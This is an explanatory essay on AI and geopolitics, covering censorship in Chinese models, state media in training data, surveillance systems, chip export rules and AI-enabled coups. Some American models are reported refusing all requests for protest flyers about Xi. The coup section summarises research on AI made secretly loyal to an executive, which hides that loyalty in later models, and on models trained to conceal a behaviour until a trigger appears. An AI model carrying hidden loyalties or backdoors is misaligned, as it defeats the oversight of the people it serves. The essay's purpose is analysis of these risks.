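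A separate audit found that DeepSeek does not consistently favour Beijing. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek and three Western models to rate six world leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi Jinping, and scored Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. It rated Taiwan and Japan highest among the countries and territories in the survey. However, it rated Xi and Vladimir Putin higher than the Western models did, and it was more favourable to Xi in Chinese than in English.

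Chang and colleagues think that many of the views in DeepSeek's answers came from its training data, nearly half of which was in English. They also found signs of deliberate restriction. DeepSeek's intermediate reasoning before it rated Xi included a note that it should avoid comment on his domestic policies.

These results are compatible with Pan and Xu's. A question about a banned protest tests whether a model will reveal information Beijing suppresses, whereas a rating of Macron tests its general outlook. Chinese regulators probably care much more about the suppressed information. A Chinese model can therefore share many Western opinions and still leave its users ignorant of particular events.

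### Chinese state media in American models

American models can carry Chinese politics too, because developers train them on enormous amounts of internet text, some of it written by governments. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of such internet text for two kinds of Chinese state material: news scripted by the Communist Party's publicity department and articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

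About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with this material, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material. Several OpenAI and Anthropic models could complete distinctive phrases from it, which suggests they were trained on it.

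Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 extra training to find out how such text affects a model. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news had a weaker effect and ordinary Chinese web pages had the weakest, so the Chinese language alone does not explain the change. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the model retrained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

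Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. Human judges, who did not know which language each answer came from, found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, the judges chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as they would have by guessing. Another model, acting as judge, found the same pattern in GPT-4o and two of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers later repeated the comparison with newer models, which also gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

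The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues examined 37 other countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models favoured its government when answering in the country's main language rather than in English.

This kind of influence depends on a country's political system and hardly at all on its technological catch-up. Turkmenistan is one of the 37 countries, and it builds no leading AI models. A government only needs to control a large amount of text and give it away. State media may make up a growing share of the text developers can use freely, because independent newspapers often charge their readers and The New York Times has sued to stop AI companies from using its articles without payment.

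The evidence about commercial models is less direct than the Llama experiment because companies keep their training data secret. Chinese text may also be more favorable to Beijing because censors have removed criticism, or because some writers sincerely support the government. Removing criticism is also state influence, but sincere support may not be.

China blocks ChatGPT, so the people most exposed to this effect are probably Chinese speakers elsewhere. In the Llama experiment, training on simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, also changed answers in other languages. The largest change was in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Waight and colleagues did not measure whether such answers change beliefs, though the 19-country experiment with Chinese state television suggests they could.

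American models also seem to observe some foreign restrictions on speech. In a test by Meta's independent Oversight Board, reported in *Fortune* (Osmonbekov, 2026), researchers in Australia asked ten models, most of them American, to write political criticism. The models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, and 14 percent of requests about five freer ones.

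Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but produced all five about Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also refused every flyer about Xi, and once explained that criticising leaders could be illegal in China. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so developers can evidently avoid the problem. Banning Chinese models would not solve it or remove Chinese state media from American training data.

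### Similar systems under different governments

Democracies also build surveillance systems. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems from six countries, from conception to current use. They looked for features that make authoritarian practices easier, such as linking many databases or leaving users unsupervised, and expected these features to differ greatly between regimes.

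| System | Use | Feature that made abuse easier | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety, United States | Reads car number plates | Police gave vague reasons for searches | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans, Britain | Find suspects in public places | Police had wide discretion and little regulation | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Flagged possible welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | Closed |
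| Lavender, Israel | Marked suspected militants in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each check | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang, China | Flags people as security threats | Combined medical, location and phone data, and singled out Uyghurs | Expanding |
| Sfera, Moscow | Recognises faces in the metro | Police used it to detain protesters | Expanding |

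The features did not depend on whether a country was a democracy or an autocracy. Both the American and the Chinese systems drew on many databases, and human checks were weak under both kinds of government. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and private owners share the data informally with police, which has helped federal agencies get around state laws. The systems also did not need advanced AI. In Xinjiang, the cameras were sophisticated, but simple rules determined who was detained.

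Only one of the six, Lavender, directly helped to select people for killing, and it belonged to a democracy, Israel. The Israeli army says analysts checked Lavender's suggestions against international law, but according to investigative reports, they often checked little more than whether the target was male. The people at risk lived in Gaza and could not vote in Israeli elections, just as Filipinos could not vote in American elections in 1900.

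This is good evidence against the idea that a democracy's AI is safe because a democracy built it, but weaker evidence that regime type makes no difference. Sania and colleagues examined only six systems, chosen partly because they were types that can enable authoritarian practices. They left for later research the features that might prevent abuse, where democracies should have their main advantage. A table of shared weaknesses also cannot show how often or how badly each government exploits them. Vague search records in an American police department and mass detention in Xinjiang both count as enabling authoritarian practices, but they are very different harms.

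What happened afterwards partly supports the view that regime type matters. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck for bias, published the pilot results and shut it down when it performed worse than the existing method. British police let outside researchers evaluate their vans. No pilot results for the Xinjiang platform have become public, and Russia's law on biometric data exempts the police and security services. But publishing results does not guarantee restraint. Moscow disclosed pilot results for Sfera and still used it against protesters, and Flock continues to expand despite critical investigations.

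The political system of the country using surveillance technology may therefore matter more than that of the country that made it. Beraja and colleagues found no clear decline in elections among mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. This too could reflect who buys and why, since a city that wants to manage traffic may buy the same cameras as a ruler who wants to find protesters. But the finding fits what happened in Amsterdam, where officials had the evidence and authority to shut a system down and could have done the same with a Chinese one.

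## Advanced AI and the argument about which state leads

A government can use cameras to identify protesters, but it still needs police officers to arrest them. In January 2026, Amodei argued that this need for people limits how repressive autocracies can be, because some people refuse to carry out the worst orders. AI that could replace these people would remove the limit.

Some historical evidence supports him. In October 1989, security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. In Beijing in May of that year, General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The party imprisoned him, and other officers carried out the order. A refusal does not always prevent a massacre, but rulers have to allow for the possibility that officers will refuse, and an army of drones would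 have no officers who might do so.

Amodei describes AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". When he wrote the essay, he thought it might be only one or two years away but could take considerably longer.

### What a ruler could do with it

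Amodei describes four uses of such AI that would help someone seize or keep power. Millions or billions of armed drones could defeat a foreign army or follow every citizen at home. Surveillance systems could break into almost any computer, read everyone's messages and list the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so openly. A personal assistant that collected information about its user over several years could gradually change their opinions. AI advisers, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", could plan a ruler's diplomacy and military strategy, including how to use the other tools.

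Some of these capabilities are closer to existing than others. The Xinjiang platform already collects a great deal of personal data but mostly lacks a good way to interpret it. There is much less evidence for mass persuasion, since the 19-country experiment with Chinese state television did not show whether the effect lasted. A drone army would need factories, mines and repair crews, so a ruler would still depend on workers until robots replaced them too. But he would need far fewer willing people than before, and could choose them for their loyalty.

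### Why the Chinese Communist Party comes first

Amodei ranks the possible abusers of AI by their access to it, the political power they already have and their history of repression. China is near the top on all three, since it has the second-strongest AI industry, a single ruling party and an AI surveillance system already used against the Uyghurs. Amodei puts democracies with strong AI industries next, because AI might let a few officials bypass the usual safeguards. Undemocratic countries with large data centres but no leading developers rank below them. Their governments could seize the computers and run other people's models on them. AI companies rank last because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

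This argument adds to the conditional version of the claim. In the formula *H* = *P* × *g*(*A*), AI increases a state's power, *P*. If Amodei is right about the need for people, it also increases *g*, the harm an autocracy does per unit of power. Suppose AI raises a closed autocracy's *P* from 1 to 10 and its *g* from 0.4 to 0.8. The harm, *H*, then grows twentyfold, from 0.4 to 8.

Amodei sees China's political system as the real danger, but his main proposal is to slow the country's technological catch-up by refusing to sell it chips, chip-making tools and data centres. The US government has some control over where chips go and almost none over how China is governed. Amodei compares selling China this technology to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

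On this argument, it makes little difference whether China copies American technology. A chip bought legally by a Chinese company is as dangerous as a smuggled one, and a model that Chinese engineers invent is as dangerous as one they distil from the answers of American models. The argument also gives no reason to withhold chips if China became a settled democracy, whereas Mearsheimer's would.

The proposal depends heavily on timing. Amodei thinks that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI will very likely fall within those years. If so, even a temporary delay could determine which country builds it first. If powerful AI takes fifteen years, China would have enough time to build its own chip industry, and the controls would give it a reason to do so.

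### American chip rules in late 2026

Current American policy is looser than Amodei wants. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, now considers some chip sales to China case by case. Its rule in the Federal Register requires the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users and an independent laboratory to check each shipment before it leaves the United States.

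In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was also limiting purchases. It let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s in August, but most of each company's US allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside mainland China, James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

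Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the third quarter, but had stopped shipping them by November. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, with about as much computing power as Cottier and Bye estimated for the Horinger site, one of the largest in China. So a single quarter of legal sales can matter a great deal to a country this short of chips, wherever its companies install them.

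On 16 November, BIS moved against Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The agency aims to stop "remote computing arrangements" in third countries from defeating the controls (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, 2026). According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule makes data centres and exporters check who owns or controls their customers. It also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass chips on.

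The government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and approved companies there, by contrast, have been able to buy advanced chips without a licence since July. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) justifies this by citing the country's defence ties with Washington, its help against Iran, its investment in the United States and its own export controls. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) names the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 among the beneficiaries. The two approved Emirati companies must become American ones by April 2027 or reapply, but the government's own access does not depend on this.

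| Buyer | Political system | Rule in late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | One-party state | Licence, case by case for some chips | National security |
| UAE government and approved firms | Monarchy without party elections | No licence | Defence ties and help against Iran |
| Singapore | Elections that one party always wins | New licence requirement | Buyers might pass chips on |
| Brazil | Democracy | New licence requirement | Buyers might pass chips on |

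These rules do not follow the buyer's political system, since a democracy now needs licences that a monarchy does not. They did not follow it under President Biden either, when his global chip rule put Israel in the same group as the Gulf monarchies, as the Washington Examiner complained. ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw* explains that Biden had earlier imposed limits on Saudi Arabia and the UAE because of their ties with Chinese technology firms. The Trump administration dropped the global rule in May 2025 and then announced large chip deals in the Gulf, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. Under both presidents, the main questions have been whether chips might reach China and how useful the buyer is to Washington.

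Regime type may still matter indirectly. The strictest controls apply to countries under American arms embargoes, most of which are autocracies, and to companies headquartered there, wherever they operate (BIS 2026). But Amodei's argument concerns what governments might do with AI, and by that standard the UAE is a poor choice for an exception. Inkstick's *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE* calls it one of the world's leading digital police states, and RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* warns that Gulf monarchies could use American AI for surveillance and repression. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) find it unclear what Washington got in return. The UAE is much too small to dominate the world, so the danger is mainly to people who live there.

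### Whether a lead in AI could become decisive

A *decisive lead* is an advantage in AI large enough that its holder could overpower or dictate to all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion partly by whether such a lead is possible. The dominance doctrine holds that the first state or company to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain one. The extinction doctrine also holds that AI will become that powerful, but predicts that humans will lose control of it. The replacement doctrine predicts that AI will take over much human work without giving anyone the means to defeat everyone else.

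Amodei's argument about China belongs mostly to the dominance doctrine, though he also takes loss of control seriously. The central idea is that AI helps build better AI. Amodei wrote that AI already produced much of Anthropic's code and was speeding up its work on the next models. Once AI can do most of the research, human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress, and whoever reaches that point first might gain a growing lead over everyone else.

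The faster AI improves, the larger the advantage a given lead provides. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one *L* months behind the other, and AI capability doubles every *D* months. The leader's AI is then 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower's. The table uses leads of three and nine months, roughly the range of recent estimates of China's lag.

| Capability doubles every | Three-month lead | Nine-month lead |
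|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 512 times |

A lead of a few months that hardly matters today could therefore become an enormous advantage, even if it got no longer. The follower would still reach the same level a few months later, unless the leader used those months to stop it. Amadori and colleagues describe a scenario in which the leader shuts down every other AI programme by threats or by force. A shortage of chips would lengthen the follower's delay, while distillation or theft would shorten it.

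A lead in AI capability also doesn't automatically give a state military power. AI might design a better drone in an afternoon, but people still have to build and test it, and Amodei accepts that the physical world may slow AI down. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet in those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, blockaded Berlin and built a bomb of its own. The Americans had few bombs at first and no easy way to use them to dictate terms. A nine-month lead in AI could run out before its holder had turned it into military power, unless AI also sped up the factories.

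### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

A country facing defeat by superior AI could threaten to use nuclear weapons, but Amodei argues that AI might find and destroy its submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. He adds that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never give the victim a clear moment to retaliate. He admits that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

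The attacker has to destroy nearly all of the defender's launchers at once, because a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. If it had a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, its chance of destroying all of them would be 82 percent with 20 launchers, 37 percent with 100, and 13 percent with 200. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that an attacker would struggle to gain enough confidence to strike even with very advanced AI, partly because the defender would keep adapting.

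That calculation treats each launcher as a separate target. A cyberattack on the command system is the most serious of Amodei's examples because it could disable all the launchers together. But the attacker could hardly rehearse it, and would have to attack to learn whether it worked. Deterrence therefore seems likely to survive a modest lead, and perhaps a large one. It does little against the slow kind of takeover, since no government would start a nuclear war over people's use of a chatbot.

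### Whether AI would make dictators less secure

Amodei assumes that AI strengthens an autocrat's hold on power, but it might also weaken that hold. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that autocrats already struggle to learn what their subjects think, because people hide their opinions. An AI that learns from this distorted information will repeat the errors in it, and the ruler will trust those errors more because they come from a machine. Monitoring private conversations would solve part of the problem until people learned to watch what they said in private too.

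A government that replaces soldiers with software also has new people to fear, because whoever maintains the drones might be able to take them over with a hidden instruction. The AI itself might not obey, and Amodei stresses elsewhere in his essay that developers cannot yet control their models reliably. Chinese regulators already make companies test whether chatbots refuse forbidden questions, so the party evidently does not fully trust the technology.

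AI could therefore protect a ruler from the public while exposing him to insiders. That would do little to help the public, because someone who seized power by taking over the drones would not need popular support any more than the previous ruler did. Farrell, Newman and Wallace's argument is also more worrying than reassuring for other countries, because a badly informed dictator with a stronger army may be more likely to start a war by mistake.

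### What a race could do

Trying to stay ahead of China also carries risks. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team can move faster by taking less care over safety, and the winner's carelessness may cause a disaster. The danger rises with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win, and it can also rise when the teams know more about each other's progress. Describing a rival's victory as the end of freedom, as Amodei comes close to doing, gives everyone a stronger reason to neglect safety.

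Amodei answers that chip controls would allow democracies to slow down. If China is a few years behind, American developers can use part of that lead to build AI more carefully. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the race being between countries. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also race each other, and a chip shortage in China doesn't make any of them wait. The companies would use the lead for safety only if a government or an agreement among them required it.

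A race could also lead to war. In the earlier example, a declining state attacked because it expected to be weaker tomorrow. Suppose now that a state behind in AI has a 30 percent chance of winning a war today and none once its rival has a decisive lead. If the prize is worth 1 today and *F* over the whole future, and war costs *c*, fighting now is worth

0.3(1 + *F*) − *c*.

Peace is worth at most 1 to the weaker state, because the leader can give up all of today's prize but will have no reason to share anything later. If *F* is 1 and *c* is 0.1, fighting is worth 0.5 and the weaker state keeps the peace. If the lead will be permanent, *F* might be 10. Fighting is then worth 3.2, so the weaker state attacks even though it will probably lose. To deter the attack, *c* would have to be more than 2.3, as it may well be in a nuclear war.

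If the chip controls succeed, China will be the state in this position. Taiwan makes this worse because its factories produce most of the world's most advanced chips. If China cannot buy those chips, it has less reason to keep the factories intact and less to lose from a war over the island.

Amadori and colleagues cite a solution proposed by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of AI's benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for rules against the spread of dangerous AI. In the example, a believable promise of more than 2.2 of the future 10 would keep the peace. But nobody could force an unbeatable United States to keep its promise, so China would have to trust the checks inside the American political system.

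### Who gains from the argument

Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, some of which give their models away. Anything that keeps chips from those developers helps Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulations that favoured it. Amodei concedes that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to rank the dangers, and says that the governance of such companies deserves a lot of scrutiny.

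Anthropic's conduct supports both sides. In September 2025 it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, which it expected to cost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. That month it also announced an investment from the sovereign wealth fund of Qatar, a Gulf monarchy. Amodei had told staff in a leaked memo that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

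Those who want to sell more chips, above all Nvidia, have interests too. Readers can judge most of Amodei's argument without trusting him, because anyone can ask whether drones would obey orders that soldiers might refuse. His own interests should count against him most when he forecasts when powerful AI will arrive, because that forecast is harder to check from outside and much of the case for chip controls depends on it.

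### A balance with no winner

Some people who accept that AI could be decisive want to prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect great powers to sabotage any rival that comes close to one, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat of sabotage alone might persuade every state to hold back.

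Like Waltz's balance between great powers, this doesn't require anyone to decide which government deserves to win. But progress in AI can be gradual and partly secret, which makes it harder to detect than a nuclear explosion. A government might strike on a false alarm or wait too long. It would also have to believe that bombing a data centre would not start a larger war.

Amodei agrees that only comparably powerful AI could defend against drones and cyberattacks, so his position also requires some kind of balance. He doubts it would last, because AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into a large one. He also argues that a balance could leave the world divided into autocratic blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each too strong for the others to defeat or for its own people to overthrow. A balance might therefore prevent conquest while doing nothing about repression, so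 it appeals most to people who fear a world war more than a permanent dictatorship abroad.

### Joint control and the Chinese proposals

If humans are likely to lose control of advanced AI, it hardly matters which government builds it. People who hold the extinction doctrine therefore tend to favour international limits. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed red lines, including a ban on AI that would substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, to cap the computing power used for training and monitor large collections of chips. Others would like governments to build the most advanced AI together, much as European countries share the particle accelerators at CERN.

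The attempt to control atomic weapons is a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, but wanted to keep its bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither trusted the other to do its part later, and the plan failed.

Cottier and Bye's work suggests that a very large secret AI site would be hard to hide from satellites, which would help inspectors. Better algorithms and small groups of chips would be much easier to hide. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, apart from limits on biological weapons, which he thinks even dictators would support. But he wants a taboo on the worst uses of AI, and suggests treating some large-scale surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. The Chinese government would be unlikely to sign an agreement on those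 terms.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups based on ideology, and barriers that keep other countries from AI technology. It also calls for AI to stay under human control, and rejects its use to manipulate opinion in other countries or interfere in their affairs. An action plan in July 2025 gave the United Nations a central role and promised help for developing countries. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same time, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

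These documents mostly fit the replacement doctrine, since they treat AI as a source of growth that everyone should share. The American decision to treat chips for the UAE largely as a matter of trade and alliance fits it too. The Chinese proposals reject the whole basis of Amodei's ranking, the idea that a country's political system should affect its access to AI. A poor country that cannot build its own models may find an offer of help and equal treatment more attractive than either an American lead or a nuclear-style balance.

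The offer also suits Beijing because the barriers it opposes are mainly American chip controls. Like Xi's earlier appeals for respect between social systems, it mainly protects governments. The 2023 initiative supports privacy and opposes discrimination, but it does not stop a government from watching its own critics with AI, the use of AI that worries Amodei most.

The two governments have agreed on a few limited measures. In September 2026, Trump and Xi decided to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which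 covered only nuclear weapons. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders did not settle their dispute over AI chips and export controls.

The November promise, if kept, would preserve some of the limit Amodei fears losing, since somebody would still have to approve an attack. But one officer who approves a thousand strikes a day is a much weaker check than a thousand soldiers who might each refuse. The promise is also hard to verify, because a software update could remove the approval step without changing anything an inspector could see.

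## Whether a democracy with the lead would stay safe

The case for wanting a democracy to lead in AI depends on it remaining a democracy once it has that power. Germany held free elections in 1932 and was a dictatorship by the end of 1933, so a neighbouring country that had trusted its constitution would have had little time to reconsider. The United States leads in AI today, and if one officer there can approve a thousand strikes, it matters who gives that officer orders, just as it would in China.

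### Why democratic checks need many people

A constitution restrains a president only if enough people refuse to help him break it. In October 1973, Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than obey, and his deputy refused too. A third official carried out the order, but the public outcry helped force Nixon from office ten months later.

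South Korea came closer to disaster on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. One of their commanders later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done it. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave in about six hours after declaring it. If the soldiers had obeyed every order, the vote might not have taken place.

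Amodei's point that autocrats need willing helpers therefore applies to elected leaders as well. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Where that expectation is missing, a tiny force can seize power. The paper cites coups by 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981, both of which succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene. Someone who controlled a small part of an automated army might succeed in the same way if they could switch off or confuse the rest.

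### How a small group could take over

Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and can control robots. They wrote in April 2025 that such AI would be far more capable than any that existed then. They think the people most likely to misuse it are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

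A head of state could ask for machines that obey him. In one scenario, an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots and trains them to obey both the law and the president, without settling which comes first. The president's demand for obedience sounds reasonable because he is the lawful commander-in-chief, but if he later gives an illegal order, some of the robots may carry it out. Loyal AI in civilian offices could help him too. Governments seldom use some of their legal powers because they lack the staff, and with cheap AI a president could, for example, have every opponent's tax returns audited.

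The head of an AI company has no army, but he could build AI that is secretly loyal to him. Once AI does most of the company's research, he could tell it to hide this loyalty in the next generation of models, which would then hide it in their successors. Eventually the army might buy weapons that run on such models. Researchers have already trained models to hide a behaviour until a particular signal appears. Davidson and colleagues concede that this is crude compared with a model that flexibly pursues someone's interests, and that in 2025 it would have been very hard to insert such a loyalty into a leading model undetected. They expect this to become easier as AI replaces the engineers who might notice, especially if outside auditors have much weaker AI than the company.

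Someone could also gain power through early access to the best models. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release the ones best at hacking or weapons design. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research. A few executives or officials with a four-month head start could then have AI that nobody else could match. They might use it to hack the army's robots, design weapons in secret, or run a much better political campaign than their opponents.

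Davidson and colleagues describe scenarios rather than forecasts, and they don't estimate how many leaders would want to seize power. A coup with robots would also require an army that had bought a great many of them. But part of the argument does not depend on robots. To stay ahead of China, a government might merge its leading AI companies into a single secret project. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for an AI programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, though it did not propose a merger. A merger would leave no equally capable competitor to audit the project's models, and the army would depend on one supplier. Merging the companies to prevent a Chinese lead could therefore make an American coup more likely.

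MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also treat a takeover by people as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. They want data centres and the chip industry spread across several democracies, and want many parties within and across countries to keep access to the best AI. If one democracy failed, the others could still resist it. But wide access also helps people who want to build biological weapons, a danger MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss too.

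They add that democratic institutions may be too slow to keep up. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, while people think and parliaments meet at the usual speed. At ten times the normal pace, a four-year presidential term would contain forty years of change, roughly the span from the first mobile phones to today's AI, and voters would get one chance in that time to remove the president.

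### How far democracy has eroded

AI would arrive in democracies that are already weakening. The two best-known recent measurements both rely on expert scores but cover different countries. One, the Bertelsmann Transformation Index from a German foundation, rates political participation, the rule of law and the stability of institutions in developing and post-communist countries. It excludes long-established rich democracies, including the United States. BTI Blog's *The Erosion of Democracy* reports that 55 percent of the countries in the index were democracies in 2006, but 56 percent were autocracies in the 2026 edition. Some of the change may come from countries added since 2006, but two thirds of the countries covered throughout are less democratic than they were.

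V-Dem's liberal democracy index covers nearly every country and runs from 0 to 1, like its electoral index, but it also counts civil liberties and the limits that courts and parliament place on the executive. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic and 18 that are becoming more democratic. The global average has fallen to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, to its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population, and to its lowest level in over fifty years if they are weighted by the size of their economies. The last figure matters most for AI, because only rich countries can afford to build the most advanced models.

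The American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. The country dropped from 20th place to 51st in 2025 alone. Some parts of the score changed much more than others.

| Part of the American score | Before the decline (2023 or 2024) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set by Congress | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
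| Limits set by courts | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Congress has become a much weaker check, while the courts have held up better. In 2025 Donald Trump signed 225 executive orders and Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. V-Dem's scores for elections did not change, but its experts reassess most of them only in election years, so most of the 2025 scores describe the 2024 election.

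Scholars disagree about how much to trust such scores. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that measures requiring little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, show little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. They suggested that the experts behind the scores may have become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that these measures don't capture subtler attacks on courts and the press. They also said they had found little evidence of growing pessimism among their experts.

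Experts mostly agree that democracy in the United States has weakened, but disagree about how much. Nord and colleagues still class the country as a democracy, though they also cite the Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky, who calls its government a type of authoritarianism. BTI Blog goes further and claims that nobody effectively oversees the executive in the United States or Israel any more, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.84 for the courts. The same article connects the loss of oversight with the two countries' attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. But the United States also invaded Iraq in 2003, when its checks on the executive were much stronger and Congress had voted to allow the war.

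### Limits on a democratic government's AI

Amodei wants democracies to have powerful AI, but he compares them to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. He would let them use AI for defence except where that would make them more like the autocracies they are resisting. He therefore completely rules out mass surveillance of a country's own citizens and mass propaganda.

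American law already restricts surveillance, but Amodei thinks AI will create gaps in those restrictions. The government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently, nobody could have listened to all the recordings, so they would have been of little use. AI could transcribe them and work out which citizens were loyal. Amodei would support new laws against this, or even a constitutional amendment.

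He is less strict about autonomous weapons and AI strategists, because democracies may need them to defend themselves. He mainly fears that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that Congress or the courts may need to oversee such weapons directly. He also wants AI companies to promise publicly that they will not stockpile weapons or use their products for propaganda.

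In 2026 the US government rejected two limits of this kind. Anthropic's contracts barred the Defense Department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In early March the department declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days.

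Limiting the government to "any lawful use" would still permit the recording of public conversations that Amodei describes, if he is right that the constitution allows it. The government could keep that option by insisting that a supplier not forbid it, without having to say that it planned any such surveillance.

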